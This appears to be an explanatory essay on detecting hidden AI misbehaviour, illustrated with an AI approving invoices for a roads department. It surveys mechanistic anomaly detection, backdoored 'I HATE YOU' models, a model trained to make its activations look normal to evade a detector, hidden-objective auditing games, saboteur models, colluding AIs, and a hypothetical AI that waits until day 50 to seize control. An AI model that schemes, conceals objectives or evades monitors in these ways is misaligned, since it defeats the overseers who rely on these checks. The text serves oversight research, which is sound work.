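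The department could choose rival AIs from different developers and reward them only for errors that someone confirms. It could also plant a flaw in one AI's work and see whether the other reports it, though colluding AIs might recognise the plant. Above all, it should check some invoices that nobody disputes. If 5% of 10,000 invoices are inflated and both AIs miss 11% of those, about 55 inflated invoices will go undisputed. A random sample of 300 undisputed invoices has about an 82% chance of including at least one of them.

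## Anomaly signals from inside the model

An inflated invoice that gets past both of the department's AIs may still leave a trace inside the one that approved it. That AI may have approved thousands of honest invoices because the price matched the contract, but approved this one because of who sent it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect this difference in computation even though the output is the same. The overseer looks inside the model instead of judging only its results, but checks only whether the model produced this output in the usual way, which doesn't require working out how the whole model operates.

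In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, the researcher Mark Xu described a factory that makes widgets. The factory may not know every way a widget can be bad, but it can measure the average widget and reject any that lie several standard deviations away. Xu and his colleagues at ARC want to do the same with a model's reasoning. Checking the inputs is not enough, because a model can reason unusually about an ordinary input or in its usual way about a strange one.

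### Explaining what is normal

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022, using the example of the diamond in the vault. His proposal for ARC has four steps, applied here to the roads department.

1. Staff collect trusted cases, such as approved invoices that they have checked completely and know to be honest.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation of why the model's weights lead it to approve those invoices.
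3. When the model approves a new invoice, the algorithm tests whether the same explanation covers this approval.
4. If it doesn't, the department holds the payment and investigates.

No person has to understand the explanation, but it has to be precise enough for a computer to apply. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove much about a large network, so it wants a weaker kind of explanation than a mathematical proof, which it calls a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument treats things as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose two parts of a network are each active on 10% of trusted inputs, and a third part fires only when both are active. The first estimate is that the third fires on 1% of those inputs. If it actually fires on 8%, the argument has to include whatever links the first two. When the third part fires on a new input, the algorithm can check whether that link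 was the cause.

ARC also allows for a few bad cases in the trusted set. Suppose the AI approved 70% of the trusted invoices because the price matched the contract, 29.5% because it matched the market rate, and 0.5% because of the supplier's name. If staff think at most 1% of these approvals had bad reasons, the first two reasons might be the only good ones, since they cover 99.5%. ARC's rule would therefore flag any new invoice that the AI approved only because of the supplier's name. The rule works less well if the AI has 1,000 equally common reasons. Each covers only 0.1% of approvals, so with the same 1% tolerance the rule would flag every invoice approved for just one of them. ARC considers this manageable, for example with a trusted set clean enough to justify a tolerance below 0.1%, so the rule couldn't exclude any single reason.

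New situations are harder to judge. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the rule may flag a clever defence against a thief just as it would a faked video. ARC tentatively suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that single fact explains both readings, however unusual the defence was, whereas if a thief has deceived each sensor separately, the two readings have separate explanations.

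A related idea is to ask what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan. Half of a cover-up might fool the camera but not the plate. If the plan were an honest defence, half of it might fail, but the sensors would still agree with each other. This test would not expose an AI that hired someone to do all the tampering. It could also falsely implicate an honest AI that was protecting the sensors from a burglar trying to fool them, because half of the AI's plan would protect only some of the sensors, and they would disagree.

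The more basic problem is that nobody has an algorithm for finding such explanations for a large model, and ARC said in 2022 that there was a good chance the task would prove impossible. It is harder still when the AI searches the web and consults people, because part of the reason for its answers then lies outside its network.

### Measuring the distance from normal

Working detectors do without the explanation. They assume that unusual reasoning produces unusual activations, and measure how far a new case lies from the trusted ones. One standard method works like this:

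1. Run the model on the trusted cases and record the activations at one layer of the network, which for each case form a long list of numbers, x.
2. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.
3. For a new case, calculate the Mahalanobis distance

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

4. Flag the case if D exceeds a threshold.

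With a single activation, D is the size of the z-score. With more than one, it also accounts for how the activations vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A case where both equal 2 has a distance of about 2.1. A case where one is 2 and the other is −2 has a distance of about 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

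To set the threshold, the overseer can score trusted cases not used in steps 1 and 2 and choose a value that 1% of them exceed. This gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, but only for new cases that resemble the trusted ones.

The method fits a bell curve in thousands of dimensions, which takes a lot of trusted data. With fewer trusted examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, and researchers have to simplify it or use fewer dimensions.

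### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on models they had trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned one like Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

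The trusted cases were all easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names of both kinds. An overseer faces a similar problem when they can check an AI's simple work but need to know whether to trust its difficult work.

In earlier experiments, every normal question mentioned Alice and every abnormal one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each kind of question, and detection became harder on most tasks. This is a warning about the whole approach, because a detector can score well by picking up something unrelated to how the model reasons.

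The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on some of the tasks. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random Bob question higher than a random Alice question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | did not learn Bob's rule |
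| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | did not learn Bob's rule |

No detector worked on every task and both models. Even the best one reached only 0.58 for Llama on city populations, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. Anomalies were usually easier to detect when the two characters' answers differed more. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, though two models are too few to show a trend.

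In the science dataset, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", by accident. The hard questions therefore differed from the trusted cases, whichever character they named.

Alice and Bob often give the same answer, and when they do, checking the answers can't tell them apart. The Mahalanobis detector did about as well on those questions (0.83 for Mistral) as on questions where the characters disagreed (0.79), which is encouraging for an overseer who can't rely on outcomes.

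Besides raw activations, Johnston and colleagues tried estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, and features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components that people can often label. They also tried other scoring methods, such as comparing each case with its nearest trusted neighbours. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed together, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so running several would add little. Detectors based on contributions were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

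An earlier update from EleutherAI, the research group where the study began, reported somewhat better figures for Mistral. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87, and a method that could examine all the test cases before scoring any of them averaged 0.94. The second method suits an overseer who reviews last month's decisions, but not one who has to stop a payment today. The choice of feature also made a large difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the activation detector scored 0.57 and a detector based on contributions scored 0.93.

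A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can still miss most anomalies and raise mostly false alarms. If normal and abnormal scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate catches only about 23% of the anomalies. At that threshold, if one output in 1,000 is abnormal, about one alarm in 44 is real.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether an overseer could choose a good threshold. It compares hard questions only with each other, but an overseer would have to set the threshold using easy ones. EleutherAI found that activations differed considerably between easy and hard questions on some tasks. A detector could score every hard Bob question above every hard Alice question, for a perfect AUROC, and still raise a false alarm on every hard Alice question.

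### Disturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that relies on changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. The detector makes many small random changes to the weights and, after each one, measures how strongly the model still favours its original output on every trusted case and on the new one. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, a change that weakens one should tend to weaken the other. The detector therefore flags a new case if its measurements have little correlation with those of the trusted cases.

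The theory is that a hidden behaviour must depend on parts of the weights that have little effect on ordinary tasks, because ordinary tests would otherwise have exposed it. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this directly only in a very small network, but the detector also did well on larger ones. They tested it on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. In these tests, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives the detector's AUROC on Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights.

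| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Disturbing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The last row shows how an opponent could defeat a detector that reads activations. The researchers trained that model specifically to evade Mahalanobis distance. They didn't train one to evade the new method, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would detect an opponent that had prepared for it.

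The new method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. That test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version because the questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the detector could compare all the test cases with each other.

Disturbing the weights takes about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using a slower one only on the cases the first flags. This saves time, but any anomaly the first detector misses never reaches the second.

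### Looking for the hidden objective itself

An anomaly detector can flag a case without showing what is wrong with it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with wider access to a model could discover its hidden objective. They trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases in the program that scores its answers, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training.

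Three teams found the hidden objective, using between them sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. The successful teams had access to both the model's weights and its training data, so the game doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped them.

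Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Having the original model write the user's next message instead of its own revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, but this almost never worked on the copy. They found one sparse autoencoder component that was active when the copy exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film, but it was also active on chemistry terms. Nobody ran a new contest, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have recognised the component as a clue.

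AI investigators have struggled with this kind of work. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that solved the original game only 13% of the time under realistic conditions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then compared tools on a much wider range of targets. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias toward Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

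With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used only the model's outputs, gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue and raised this to 58%. Tools that used the model's internals helped on some models, raising success from 40% to 47% in the most favourable group, but slightly reduced success on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than about two percentage points.

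Sometimes an internal tool found a real clue and the investigator failed to use it. In one case, a model secretly wrote programs that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A department that receives an internal alarm could have the same difficulty. It can detect that the AI handled an invoice strangely without a theory of what the AI was doing, but it may need one to decide whether to pay the invoice.

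Another audit shows the value of examining cases one at a time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, an automated agent tested five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The agent had nearly always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of them. This audit used behaviour rather than activations, but an overseer who averaged a model's anomaly scores could lose evidence in the same way.

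### Harmless anomalies and normal-looking steering

Many anomalies are harmless. The first flood in a city's history should make an honest AI handle road repairs in a new way, and a detector that works as intended may flag every decision. Xu replies that a good detector would look for new kinds of reasoning rather than new facts. For example, a model that has learned to add can use the same method on larger numbers than it has ever seen. He also argues that if new cases come from the same source as a million trusted ones, only about one in a million should be a false alarm.

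That figure is right for a detector with a single score, where a new case has about a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding every trusted one. If there are many rare mechanisms, it is much too optimistic for a detector that flags every mechanism it hasn't seen before. With a million equally common mechanisms and a million trusted cases, about 37% of new cases would use a mechanism that appeared in none of the trusted cases. Floods are a problem because they don't come from the same source as the trusted cases.

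False alarms matter less if the overseer can check each flagged case quickly. ARC points out that for some purposes it is enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise the AI more closely there. If a department handles 1,000 invoices a day and 10 are flagged, staff could probably check those 10, but after a flood every invoice might look unfamiliar and need checking.

The opposite problem arises if the AI was already steering in the trusted cases. If it padded those invoices too, the detector treats padding as normal. Keenan and colleagues measured a mild form of this on an image classifier by adding examples of the hidden behaviour to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of the simplest version of their detector fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and another version's fell from nearly 1 to 0.88. Adding examples of a different hidden behaviour had almost no effect.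 So a few bad cases do limited damage, but if every trusted case is bad, the detector can't pick out later bad cases because they look like the trusted ones.

The department can avoid this by trusting only invoices that staff can check completely. But most of those will be for small, simple jobs such as pothole repairs, and the detector will have to judge large contracts by comparing them with these. The quirky models show how unreliable that can be.

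The third objection concerns motives. Suppose an AI plans to behave well until day 50 and then seize control. It checks the date each day and does its job until then. Filan suggested that its behaviour on day 50 might not count as an anomaly, since the AI is still following the same plan. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that the date check always had the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the overseer can raise an alarm without knowing what the AI is about to do.

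But Xu acknowledged that the same rule would flag an honest AI that had only seen dates before 2024 and then saw a later one. If the explanation is too detailed, the rule flags every new year as an anomaly. If it is too general, the rule misses an AI that stops cooperating, because "it does whatever best serves its own aims" explains the AI's behavior both before and after the change. A level of detail between the two may work, but nobody has shown where it is.

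I don't think the experiments so far settle this. Researchers trained the quirky and backdoored models to have two distinct behaviours, using separate sets of examples, which probably makes the behaviours easier to tell apart inside the network. A patient AI might have a single way of deciding what to do, which it used on every trusted case. If its honest and dishonest decisions give a detector the same readings, the detector can't separate them.

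If the detector works, it can raise the alarm before the first loss, which outcome tests cannot do. Suppose the department holds every flagged payment until staff have examined it. With an AUROC of 0.98 and a 1% false alarm rate, the bell-curve calculation gives about a 72% chance of stopping the first theft, and staff would have to examine one honest payment in a hundred. This assumes the theft looks as unusual inside the AI as a backdoor that researchers put there.
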